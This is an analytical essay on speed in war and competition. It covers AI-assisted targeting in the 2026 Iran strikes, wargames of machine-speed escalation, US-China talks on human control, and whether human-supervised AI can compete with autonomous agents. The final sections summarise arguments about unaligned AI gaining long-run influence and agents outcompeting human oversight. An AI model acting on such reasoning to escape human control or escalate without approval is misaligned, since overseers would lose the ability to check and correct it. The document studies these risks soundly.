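Whether a surprise attack decided the war depended mainly on whether the attacker could finish before the victim recovered. Catching the American carriers at Pearl Harbor would have given Japan more time but probably would not have changed the winner, since the United States commissioned 17 large carriers before the war ended. The Soviet Union replaced most of the aircraft it lost in the 1941 German attack within about a year, while it was still fighting. Egypt also recovered after Israel's 1967 attack, but only after it had lost the Sinai.

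By the test used so far, quicker warning could have changed the 1967 war. If Egypt's pilots had been in the air half an hour earlier, Israel might have lost many of its jets and would have had to fight for control of the sky. Half an hour's warning at Pearl Harbor could have saved ships and lives, but the United States won the Pacific war without it.

Even Israel's victory settled only the war, not the conflict with Egypt, which attacked across the Suez Canal in October 1973 and recovered the last of the Sinai in 1982 under a peace treaty. Two famous attacks are too few to show how often surprise works, and these two differed in too many ways to tell exactly how much each condition contributed.

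### How AI sped up the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Over the remaining 37 days, they averaged about 320 targets a day, about a third of the first day's total.

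Much of this work went through the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. Anthropic's Claude, which runs inside Maven, helped planners sort the information and set priorities. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

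Faster warnings shorten pilots' reaction time. If a missile reaches its target in five minutes, a warning that takes 20 minutes to arrive is useless, but one that takes three seconds helps crews a great deal. Producing target lists faster mainly increases output, because most factories and bases will still be there the next day, although mobile launchers and leaders may not be.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, stresses in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that Claude is a decision support system, not a weapon. People chose what to strike, so American targeting was closer to the advice-only arrangement than to an autonomous agent. Lindsay adds that the military could use AI this way only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people.

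The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists more than 2,000 command targets, 1,500 air-defence targets, 1,450 targets in the arms industry, 600 naval targets, 450 ballistic-missile targets and about 800 targets related to attack drones.

### What the strikes achieved

General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said the president had set three military objectives: to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its arms industry. The White House said in April that American forces had met all three in 38 days. It said they had destroyed 150 warships, every submarine and most of Iran's ballistic missiles.

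The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported in May that US intelligence estimated Iran still had about 70% of its pre-war missiles and mobile launchers, and had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile sites. President Trump put the remaining missiles at 18% or 19%. The intelligence estimates come from leaks, and underground missiles are hard to count, but several officials described the estimates to different newspapers.

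If they are right, Iran's reserves and replacements blocked the attempt to destroy its missiles. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Iran's resilience partly to five decades of investment in deep underground sites, including spares in case some were lost. Faster targeting does not help bombs reach missiles buried too deep. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran had also reopened storage sites, repaired damaged missiles and assembled some that were nearly complete when the war began.

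The political aims went further than the military ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) lists ending Iran's support for terrorist groups and ensuring it cannot acquire a nuclear weapon. Trump also called at times for Iranians to take over their government, as did Israel's prime minister.

The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and surprise probably helped. His son succeeded him on 8 March and the government survived. Price and Jalonick (2026) reported in *U.S. intel assessment* that, before the war, American intelligence had judged regime change unlikely whether the war was short or long. Israel had its own army ready to exploit the opening in 1967, but regime change in Iran depended on an uprising by unarmed people, weeks after the government had killed thousands of protesters.

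It is unclear how much the war has done to keep Iran from a nuclear weapon. Iran's other enrichment plants had already been wrecked or badly damaged in June 2025, before this war. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that Iran still had not let United Nations inspectors return to the bombed sites or see a further plant at Isfahan. Iran has also vowed to keep all of its enriched material, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. Its network of armed allies survives too, as the Houthis in Yemen have repeatedly attacked Saudi Arabia this autumn.

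Iran meanwhile took control of the Strait of Hormuz, which was hard to take back. Its attacks and threats stopped most commercial traffic through the strait, and the flow of oil fell by 20 million barrels a day. The Congressional Research Service notes that small drones, mines and boats may be harder to eliminate than the missiles and large ships that the United States had targeted. A defender has to protect nearly all tankers, because an occasional hit is enough to keep the rest away.

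That made the war depend on endurance as well as firepower. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimated the American military cost at about $40 billion while the June ceasefire still held. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and by November the Pentagon's estimate was $48.3 billion. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Trump and the vice president have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's midterm defeat.

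Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the military had mostly exhausted its list of targets. After that, finding targets faster could add little unless new ones appeared. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

The war is not over, so this is an interim result. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes and the United States was blockading Iran's ports. The blockade could still force concessions. Iran has also lost most of its navy, and might have been more dangerous by now if nobody had attacked it. But the 38 days of intense bombing, only 14% of the time from the first strike to that report, had not settled the conflict.

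### Escalation at machine speed

Escalation in Iran was slow enough for people to interrupt. On 18 March Israel struck an Iranian gas facility, and Iran retaliated against energy sites in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. On 21 March Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait or lose its power plants, and Iran threatened energy sites across the region. Two days later Trump postponed the strikes, citing talks that Iran denied were happening, and then extended the pause to 6 April. If software had carried out both threats immediately, there would have been no time to postpone the strikes.

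Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, explored this danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In their wargame, human players on the two sides of a conventional conflict controlled forces that included AI and autonomous systems. They could choose how much autonomy to give these systems, and used the settings to signal resolve. Handing control to a machine can work as a threat, much as a public pledge does, because it makes backing down harder.

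The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attack on them would kill people, making a strong response more likely.

Wong and colleagues called the study exploratory, and it did not cover nuclear war. One game can show that something is possible but not how often it would happen. The outcome of any such game also depends on how its designers expect machines to behave. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to replay the same crisis many times, changing only the machines' reaction time.

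CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes related fears of "flash wars", a name that recalls the flash crash of 2010. In newer experiments, AI models make the decisions themselves. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis and concluded that nobody yet knows why such systems escalate. A compulsory pause would help if they escalate because they react too quickly. If the cause is poor judgment of the crisis, a pause would help only if a person used it to overrule them.

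How much control governments give to machines may also depend on how safe they feel. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation if they are confident they could retaliate after a first strike.

### Can a government keep automation tactical?

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that automating only small battlefield decisions and leaving strategy to people will do little to contain the strategic effects. Leaders base their decisions on what has happened on the battlefield and what their staff tell them about it, and AI would shape both. A machine's prediction that a convoy is hostile can lead a commander to attack, which can create a crisis that the president has to handle.

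Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. In a complex, *tightly coupled* system, meaning one in which each event quickly causes the next, a local failure can spread before anyone understands it. More slack between events gives people time to recover. Johnson's argument is theoretical and does not establish how often a tactical mistake would have strategic consequences.

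In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) start from the economic principle that when something becomes cheaper, whatever people need to use with it becomes more valuable. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and prediction needs good data and judgement about which outcomes matter. A system might predict with 90% confidence that a building is a barracks, but somebody has to decide whether a 10% chance of killing civilians is acceptable. War often makes data unreliable and goals disputed, so they expect AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction, and to make people more important.

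Johnson agrees that human judgement will matter more. Together, the two arguments imply that the people whose judgement matters most may have the least time to use it, or may base it on the machine's own output, and neither argument solves this problem.

A strike on the first day of fighting in Iran shows why current data matters. A missile hit a school in Minab and killed 168 people, mostly children, according to the Congressional Research Service. O'Connor gives a later figure of 156. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting information. Within two weeks, 46 senators had written to demand answers, including whether AI was used. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so AI's role, if any, remains uncertain.

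The military had spent two months building up its forces near Iran. Planners can check a fixed site long before a war, so a military can strike 1,000 targets in a day without having chosen them that day. But the information goes out of date, so somebody has to check it again shortly before the strike, and that work grows with the number of targets.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza that show how this checking can shrink. Anonymous Israeli sources told journalists that AI had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source, describing a different system, reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. At that rate, one person could approve 100 targets in about 33 minutes. Reviewing each one for an hour would take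 more than a dozen people a full working day. Commanders can hire those people, accept fewer targets or let the review become a formality. The sources described pressure to approve more targets.

Hiring more reviewers may not be enough for nuclear warning, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Amoroso and colleagues accept that AI might detect a launch sooner, but argue that leaders would need extra time to verify the warning. If AI saved four minutes and the extra checks took six, leaders would have two minutes less to decide.

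## Can the slower side choose or change the timescale?

The number of minutes leaders get to respond to a nuclear warning depends on where their country keeps its missiles and what they decided beforehand. In many other contests, the slower side can also change how long it has to respond. It can prolong the contest, make a first strike pointless, decide its responses in advance, or persuade its rival to slow down as well. A faster rival can counter each of these methods.

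### Prolonging the contest

In 217 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed a Roman army in an ambush at Lake Trasimene. Rome gave emergency command to Quintus Fabius Maximus, who refused to meet Hannibal in open battle. Fabius followed at a distance, kept to high ground where Hannibal's cavalry could do little, and attacked his foraging parties. Hannibal was far from home and received few reinforcements, while Rome could raise new armies from a large population.

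Hannibal responded by making delay unpopular. His troops burned farms in sight of Fabius's army and, according to ancient historians, spared Fabius's own land so that Romans would suspect a secret deal. The next year Rome sent a much larger army to fight at Cannae and lost perhaps 50,000 men in a day. After that, the Romans mostly avoided large battles with Hannibal in Italy, where he stayed until 203 BC without taking Rome. Delay gave Rome time to conquer Carthaginian Spain and invade Africa, though it did not defeat Carthage on its own.

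Mao Zedong set out a theory of such wars in *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures he gave in 1938, a year after Japan began its full-scale invasion of China. Japan had the better army, but it was a much smaller country and lacked the people and materials for a long occupation. Mao predicted that Japan would advance, stall as it spread its troops too thinly, and then retreat before a Chinese counter-offensive.

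Mao wanted a long war made up mostly of short battles. Suppose reinforcements need two hours to reach an isolated garrison. If guerrillas attack without warning and win in 40 minutes, they have another 80 to get away. The occupier may have faster communications, but the guerrillas choose when and where to fight, and they try to enter only the fast contests they have prepared for.

China did outlast Japan, but not in the way Mao predicted. Japan could still launch a huge offensive in China in 1944, and it surrendered in 1945 mainly because of American victories in the Pacific, the atomic bombs and the Soviet Union's entry into the war. Estimates of Chinese deaths commonly range from 10 to 20 million.

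Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argues that a stronger country may give up a war it has the means to continue because the two sides have unequal stakes. Insurgents face occupation and cannot invade the outside power, so the war is total for them and limited for their opponent. Even at the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population. The United States could have sent far more, but the government would have had to persuade the public that the war was worth it.

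Insurgents can therefore win by wearing down their opponent's political ability to continue. Only 3% of French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but defeat there left the French government unable to send more troops. In Algeria, the French army crushed the rebels' network in the capital, but France still gave up the war within four years. In a war of attrition, the side that values the prize more tends to hold out longer, and by Mack's argument that may be the weaker side.

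A stronger side can reply by making a long war easier to bear. It can warn its public at the start that victory will take years, or find a way to fight with fewer losses. An army that replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous machines would suffer fewer deaths, which could remove one of the main pressures to leave. The war would still cost money and compete with other political aims, so a strategy of delay would be less effective but could still work.

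### How often do weak sides win by fighting differently?

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested a related idea on wars between 1800 and 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the result for the stronger side because it usually has commitments elsewhere, and kept only wars in which the resulting ratio was at least five to one. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about 50 to one.

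He then sorted strategies by their target. A *direct* strategy aims at the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while an *indirect* strategy aims at the enemy's will to fight. The indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare for a weak side and, for a strong side, what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, which includes killing civilians and bombing cities to break morale. He expected the strong side to win when both used the same approach, and the weak side to win when the approaches differed.

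| Approaches | Wars | Strong side won | Weak side won or drew | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | About 148 | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| Opposite | 22 | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

The appendix lists 197 wars, but the strategies are known for only about 170 of them. The two sides used opposite approaches in 6% of wars in 1800–1849 and 22% in 1950–1998, and weak sides also did better in the later period.

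The difference between 24% and 63% is large, but the 63% comes from only 22 wars, of which weak sides succeeded in 14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. Weak sides also succeeded in about 35 wars where both sides used the same approach, so most of their successes did not come from fighting differently.

One of those successes was Israel's six-day victory in 1967. Israel counts as the weak side because the measure of strength includes people and troops but not training, equipment or planning. It won partly through surprise and speed rather than delay.

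Several of Arreguín-Toft's coding decisions are also open to criticism. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which makes sense if the insurgents wanted only to survive, but not if they wanted to govern. The appendix lists the Tamil rebellion as ending in 1990 in a strong-side failure, although Sri Lanka's government crushed the rebels in 2009. It lists the war between China and Japan as ending in 1941, four years early, and records a win for the stronger side without identifying which side that was.

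Wars with several phases are harder still to classify. If the strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft used the final combination. If several combinations occurred at once, he judged which had been decisive. He says he classified Vietnam as an opposite-approach war for this reason, but the appendix lists it as same-approach. Moving it would give weak sides 15 successes in 23 opposite-approach wars, or 65%, so this error does not undermine his conclusion.

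A more serious problem is that sides do not choose strategies at random. A weak side with mountains to hide in and a friendly population is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, but those advantages would probably have improved its chances with any strategy. The average war lengths don't prove that delay causes victory either, because a weak side that collapses early can't go on to win a long war. Arreguín-Toft accepts that the data can show only a correlation, and adds a case study of Vietnam to support his explanation.

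*Rage Against the Machines* (2009) gives a different reason why states have become worse at defeating insurgents. Since the First World War, armies have come to rely on vehicles, and armies structured this way find it harder to collect information from local people. If that is the main cause, a stronger side could improve its results by changing its army, even if the insurgents fought as before.

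In the data, weak sides that avoided the strong side's way of fighting did better than weak sides that accepted it, but nobody knows how much switching would have helped those that accepted it.

### Removing the reward for moving first

A nuclear war could be over long before a strategy of delay had any effect. A country that fears a sudden attack needs a way to make that attack not worth launching.

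In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, published *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which challenged the belief that any two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. A potential attacker cares about the weapons its victim could still use after an attack, and Wohlstetter listed the obstacles to using them. The weapons must survive the attack, and the victim's leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets.

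Suppose a country has 1,000 bombers at known airfields and an attack destroys 90% of them. If half of the remaining crews receive the order and half of those get through, 25 bombers reach their targets. Now suppose a country has only 100 missiles, on hidden submarines. If 90% survive, 90% of those receive the order and 80% of those work, about 65 reach their targets.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why vulnerable weapons are dangerous even when neither side wants a war. In "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", he imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way.

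The temptation to strike first depends on how much a first strike achieves. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if its rival struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, because its attack would destroy many of the rival's missiles, and nothing if neither struck. Striking then makes sense once the country thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If the rival's missiles are on submarines and nearly all would survive, the country might lose 95 by striking first, so it would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack. Each side therefore benefits when the other side's weapons are safe, because a rival that does not fear losing them has less reason to shoot early.

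Missiles in known locations put leaders under pressure to *launch on warning*, or fire them after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Suppose the warheads arrive in 30 minutes. If it takes ten minutes to confirm the attack and reach the president, and five to send the order and launch, the president has at most 15 minutes to decide. Published estimates of the decision time are often ten minutes or less. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive too soon to leave any.

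Leaders with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait to find out whether a warning of missile attack is real. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government that can still retaliate after an attack doesn't need to rely on such a judgement, because it can wait half an hour to see whether the missiles arrive.

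American missile submarines patrol for about 77 days on average. If an attack came halfway through a patrol, the submarine could in principle stay at sea for another 38 days before retaliating, more than 3,000 times as long as the president's 15 minutes. Submarines make the response window long enough for people to deliberate, without anybody having to react faster.

An attacker could try to find the submarines, and better sensors and AI might eventually make that easier. The attacker could also destroy the leaders or the radio links they need to send an order, so a country with perfectly hidden submarines may still need to react quickly. A more cautious rival could avoid nuclear weapons and seize something too small to justify a nuclear response.

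### Deciding in advance

Britain can retaliate even if an attack kills its leaders. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Because prime ministers write these letters before any attack, they can take days to decide on instructions that a commander can read in a minute.

Contingency plans and standing rules work the same way. If staff spend three weeks agreeing in advance how to respond to a blockade, and then ten minutes finding and issuing the order, the response takes ten minutes. An advice-only actor can use AI throughout the three weeks to suggest events the staff have not considered and test the plan against them.

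Two incidents show what can go wrong. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a gun that could detect and shoot down missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby, so it could not stop them. It might have failed even if switched on, because part of the ship may have blocked its view. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The Patriot system had misidentified the jet as an enemy missile because its rules for recognising one type of missile were too broad. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and accepted the system's identification.

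A rule that is too restrictive can let an attack through, while one that is too permissive can cause friendly-fire deaths. People have time to test for both mistakes before they use a rule, but they cannot test it against events they have not imagined.

A rival that learns an automatic rule can exploit it. If a company's software disconnects any laptop that sends out more than ten gigabytes overnight, an attacker can steal nine gigabytes each night, or halt the company's work by triggering the rule on hundreds of laptops. The company can keep its rules secret and change them often, but it also needs people on duty to handle cases the rules do not cover.

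Plans can also be hard to abandon. On 1 August 1914 the German emperor, hoping France and Britain might stay out of the war, wanted to send the whole army against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that deploying a million men had taken a year to plan and could not be improvised. The plan let Germany mobilise quickly, but only for a war that began in the west. Germany's leaders would have had more choice if they had spent another year preparing an alternative.

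### Does an automatic defence still count as advice?

Suppose an AI recommends the rule about laptops, a person approves it, and an ordinary program enforces it without anyone approving each disconnection. Is the company still an advice-only actor?

The argument for "yes" is that a person made the decision, as an engineer does when choosing a fuse. The AI finished its work before the rule came into force. It does not observe the network or choose what to disconnect, and the rule would work the same way if the AI were switched off. A person can read the rule, predict what it will do and repeal it. If the AI's work here did not count as advice, neither would a chatbot's help with the settings of a burglar alarm.

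The argument for "no" is that the AI's judgement now takes effect without anyone checking it in the situation where it matters. Approval may also mean little. A team could check all 1,024 combinations of a rule with ten yes-or-no conditions in a few days, but a rule with 40 conditions has about 1.1 trillion. If an AI wrote the longer rule and a manager signed it after reading a summary, the manager would not know what choices they had approved.

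Each argument is right about a different kind of system. In an advice-only organisation, people take every action, so a standing rule is compatible only if setting it up counts as the action. Counting it that way is reasonable when the people who approve the rule can predict what it will do in each kind of situation, and the rule stays the same until they change it. A program that disconnects laptops above a fixed limit meets both conditions. A trained model that flags suspicious machines from network traffic fails the first, even if its parameters never change, because nobody can predict which machines it will flag.

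Frequent rule changes can also turn an AI from an adviser into the decision-maker. An AI that proposes changes once a month, with a week for people to test them, is still advising. If it rewrites the rules every ten minutes and a tired employee accepts each version, it is in effect running the defence. There is no exact point where advice becomes control, so an organisation that wants its AI only to advise should limit how complex the rules are and how often they change.

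### Agreeing to slow down

A slower side can also ask everyone to slow down. Every order on a stock exchange has to pass through the exchange, so it can impose a short delay on incoming orders, as the American exchange IEX does. Countries have no central body that can impose a delay on them, so they have to agree on one and keep to it.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

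Bessent described the agreement broadly, as covering "any military decisions", and narrowly, as saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under the narrow version, a president could have approved the bombing of Iran once and let software choose every target. The broad version would have required people to take part in the decision on each of more than 13,000 targets.

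The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

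The two governments had put other measures in writing after an earlier summit in Washington that September. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. China's list of results contains no promise about human control.

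In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower promise, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither the 2024 statement nor Bessent's account of the 2026 one includes a way for either side to check that the other is keeping its word.

A requirement that drones wait for a person's approval would be difficult to check. When the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could watch and count them. But the same drone may be able to operate with or without approval, so inspectors cannot tell by looking at it whether it waits, and an engineer could remove the requirement with a software update after they leave. Even records of every approval would not show whether the person had thought about the decision.

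The incentive to cheat on an agreement to slow down is strongest where reaction speed matters most. If human approval takes ten of the 15 seconds a missile defence has to respond, each side will suspect the other of planning to skip approval in a war. A side with slower systems might gain a great deal if its rival kept the agreement, but lose badly if the rival only pretended to.

Countries can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on physical delays that are easier to check. If two rivals stored their nuclear warheads away from their missiles, each would need hours to prepare an attack, whatever its software could do. Inspectors could visit the storage sites. But a country that secretly kept some warheads on its missiles would gain an advantage, so such an agreement is safer if each side also has a force that can survive a surprise attack.

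An unwritten agreement may still be useful because it gives officials a reason to object to a fully automatic system. The September channel also gives them a way to ask about an incident before they retaliate. But neither government should yet plan its defences assuming that the other will wait for a human decision.

### When is the choice available?

A slower side can use time only if it survives the opening. Rome lost an army at Cannae and raised others, but Egypt lost the Sinai in 1967 before it could rebuild its air force. Guerrillas also need somewhere to retreat, such as mountains or a friendly country across the border, and enough local support to supply food, information and recruits. Arreguín-Toft points out that they must leave their farms, towns and families within the enemy's reach.

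The rival must also want something that takes time to obtain. An occupier that wants to govern a country needs its people to obey for years, so they can refuse to cooperate long after the occupier's army has won. A trader who wants to buy shares at an out-of-date price can do so in a few microseconds. The seller cannot then prolong the contest, although it can change how it trades in future.

Finally, delay must not favour the rival. Suppose two countries have equal industrial output, but one doubles its output every year and the other every two years. After two years the first produces twice as much as the second, so waiting would hurt the slower-growing country. If the rates were reversed, waiting two years would double that country's relative strength. A side that reacts slowly should therefore compare how quickly each side is growing, finding allies and running out of money before it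 decides to play for time.

Delay was disastrous for the Boers in their war with the British in South Africa. They were the weaker side, though their horsemen often moved faster than British columns, and they too hoped to outlast their opponent. After the British captured the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in March 1900, the remaining Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. Arreguín-Toft reports that they decided to continue as guerrillas because they trusted the British to show restraint toward their families, who would be in British hands.

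The British burned farms and moved Boer civilians into concentration camps, which cut the guerrillas off from food and information. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, and thousands of black South Africans died in separate ones. The Boers surrendered in May 1902 and were promised eventual self-government. The extra two years of fighting may have won them that promise, but they lost their independence and far more of their people than if they had stopped in 1900. They had survived the opening phase of the war, and Britain's goal took time to achieve. But the delay also gave Britain time to change its methods, and the Boers couldn't protect the civilians Britain targeted.

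## Can an advice-only actor beat rivals who use autonomous agents?

A contest that lasts months instead of minutes gives people time to think, but it gives their rival the same amount of time. If the rival's agents work throughout without waiting for anyone, the extra time may help the rival more. Whether an advice-only actor can keep up depends on how much long-range plans improve with better AI, and on how much work goes undone when people have to take every action.

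### Do long-range plans reward intelligence?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that people assisted by AI could compete successfully against an AI that plans for the long term. They were answering the fear that such a system would take control from humanity, but their main thought experiment is a business rivalry between a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers and a firm run entirely by AI.

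One argument starts from the premise that large real-world systems are chaotic, so forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Weather forecasting works this way. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster whose starting measurements are a thousand times more accurate can see only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings cancel the advantage. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

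Barak and Edelman also argue that AI is best at work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. They therefore expect an AI engineer to beat an unaided human engineer easily, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

Barak and Edelman use the term *AI adviser* for a system that predicts the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could question the reasoning and check the market share a few months later. An *AI chief executive* would choose a whole strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess move that gives up the queen because of what will happen many turns later. With 30 possible moves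 at each turn, a full justification ten turns deep would cover about 590 trillion lines of play. The firm would have to take the strategy on trust and would benefit only if it followed it to the end. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would work outside games, because surprises spoil a plan that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves.

This is a good argument against elaborate plans, but it does not favour slow actors. A firm can do without long forecasts if it corrects its course often. If demand for a product changes unpredictably every week, a firm that adjusts its prices daily will probably beat one that does so monthly, even without a forecast for next year. Chaos shifts value from foresight to quick correction, which agents are good at.

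The argument also allows more use of autonomous agents than it seems to. Barak and Edelman define short-term AI by its goals and include systems that drive cars or carry out trades, so the AI engineers in their human-led firm could do the work themselves. If Barak and Edelman are right, people can safely keep strategy for themselves, but that doesn't show they can carry it out by hand and still compete.

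### Chief executives' test scores

Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the average scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or country, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. Actual leaders score much closer to average.

| Occupation | Score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
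|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Critics of the essay replied that nobody can infer from such scores how much intelligence matters for planning. The tests measure only some mental abilities, chief executives also rely on years of experience, and boards don't always pick the best candidate. Even if a higher score improves the average candidate's performance, the best performers may have only moderately high scores. Suppose performance as a chief executive has a correlation of only 0.25 with test scores, and boards choose the best 0.1% of performers. Those people would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in performance but only 0.84 in test scores, almost exactly the Swedish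 figure for large firms.

The table contains some evidence for the critics. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, and the heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors. Boards at least believe some kind of ability is worth paying for. But all these figures compare people with one another, and an AI system may differ from any person by far more than a mayor differs from a doctor, so the Swedish data can't settle the question.

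### Why agents may beat tools

The essayist Gwern, however, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tool AIs at both acting and learning. A tool AI only supplies information, which people review and act on, so a firm that uses one is an advice-only actor.

The argument for letting AI act on its own applies Amdahl's law to human oversight. As a trading firm's software gets faster, for example, a human overseer accounts for a growing share of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing the overseer. The firm may remove the overseer even if the AI is worse in other respects.

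Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. But it may get that experience by making serious mistakes.

The argument about learning is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at next. Suppose engineers want to know at which of 1,024 temperature settings a component begins to fail. A system that picks each test can try the middle of the remaining range every time and find the exact setting in ten tests. A system given randomly chosen tests will usually need hundreds.

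An advice-only actor can keep this advantage by having the AI recommend each test and a person run it, which still takes only ten tests. As with research experiments run one after another, the human work slows the process only a little if each test takes a day, but a great deal if each takes a second, so Gwern's argument is strongest for software, simulations and markets.

A related argument treats an agent as a feedback loop. The agent uses data, money and computing power to get more of all three, then repeats the process with the larger stock. People and companies with AI tools also work this way, but an agent can use the same tools without waiting for a person on each turn. On this view, a person in the loop contributes nothing to its progress.

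Human approval slows a feedback loop more when each turn is short. A loop that takes ten days and adds 5% to an agent's resources each time multiplies them nearly sixfold in a year, as does one that takes an hour and adds 0.02%. If a rival has to add an hour of human approval to every turn, it ends the year less than 1% behind in the ten-day loop, but 58% behind in the hourly one. The feedback argument rests on analogies rather than measurements, and nobody has shown that the loops that matter most, such as raising money or building factories, can be completed in an hour.

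### Can people copy a strategy they can't carry out?

Even if agents find better strategies, their rivals may be able to copy those strategies. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examines the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much. If the AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled the rest, people could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group were as effective as the AI, people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

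Christiano thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with, and lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, people might spend much of their wealth enjoying life now. If the AI invested all of its 1% and people invested a tenth of their 99%, the AI would have about 9% of total investment. People are also easier to threaten because they need food and clean air.

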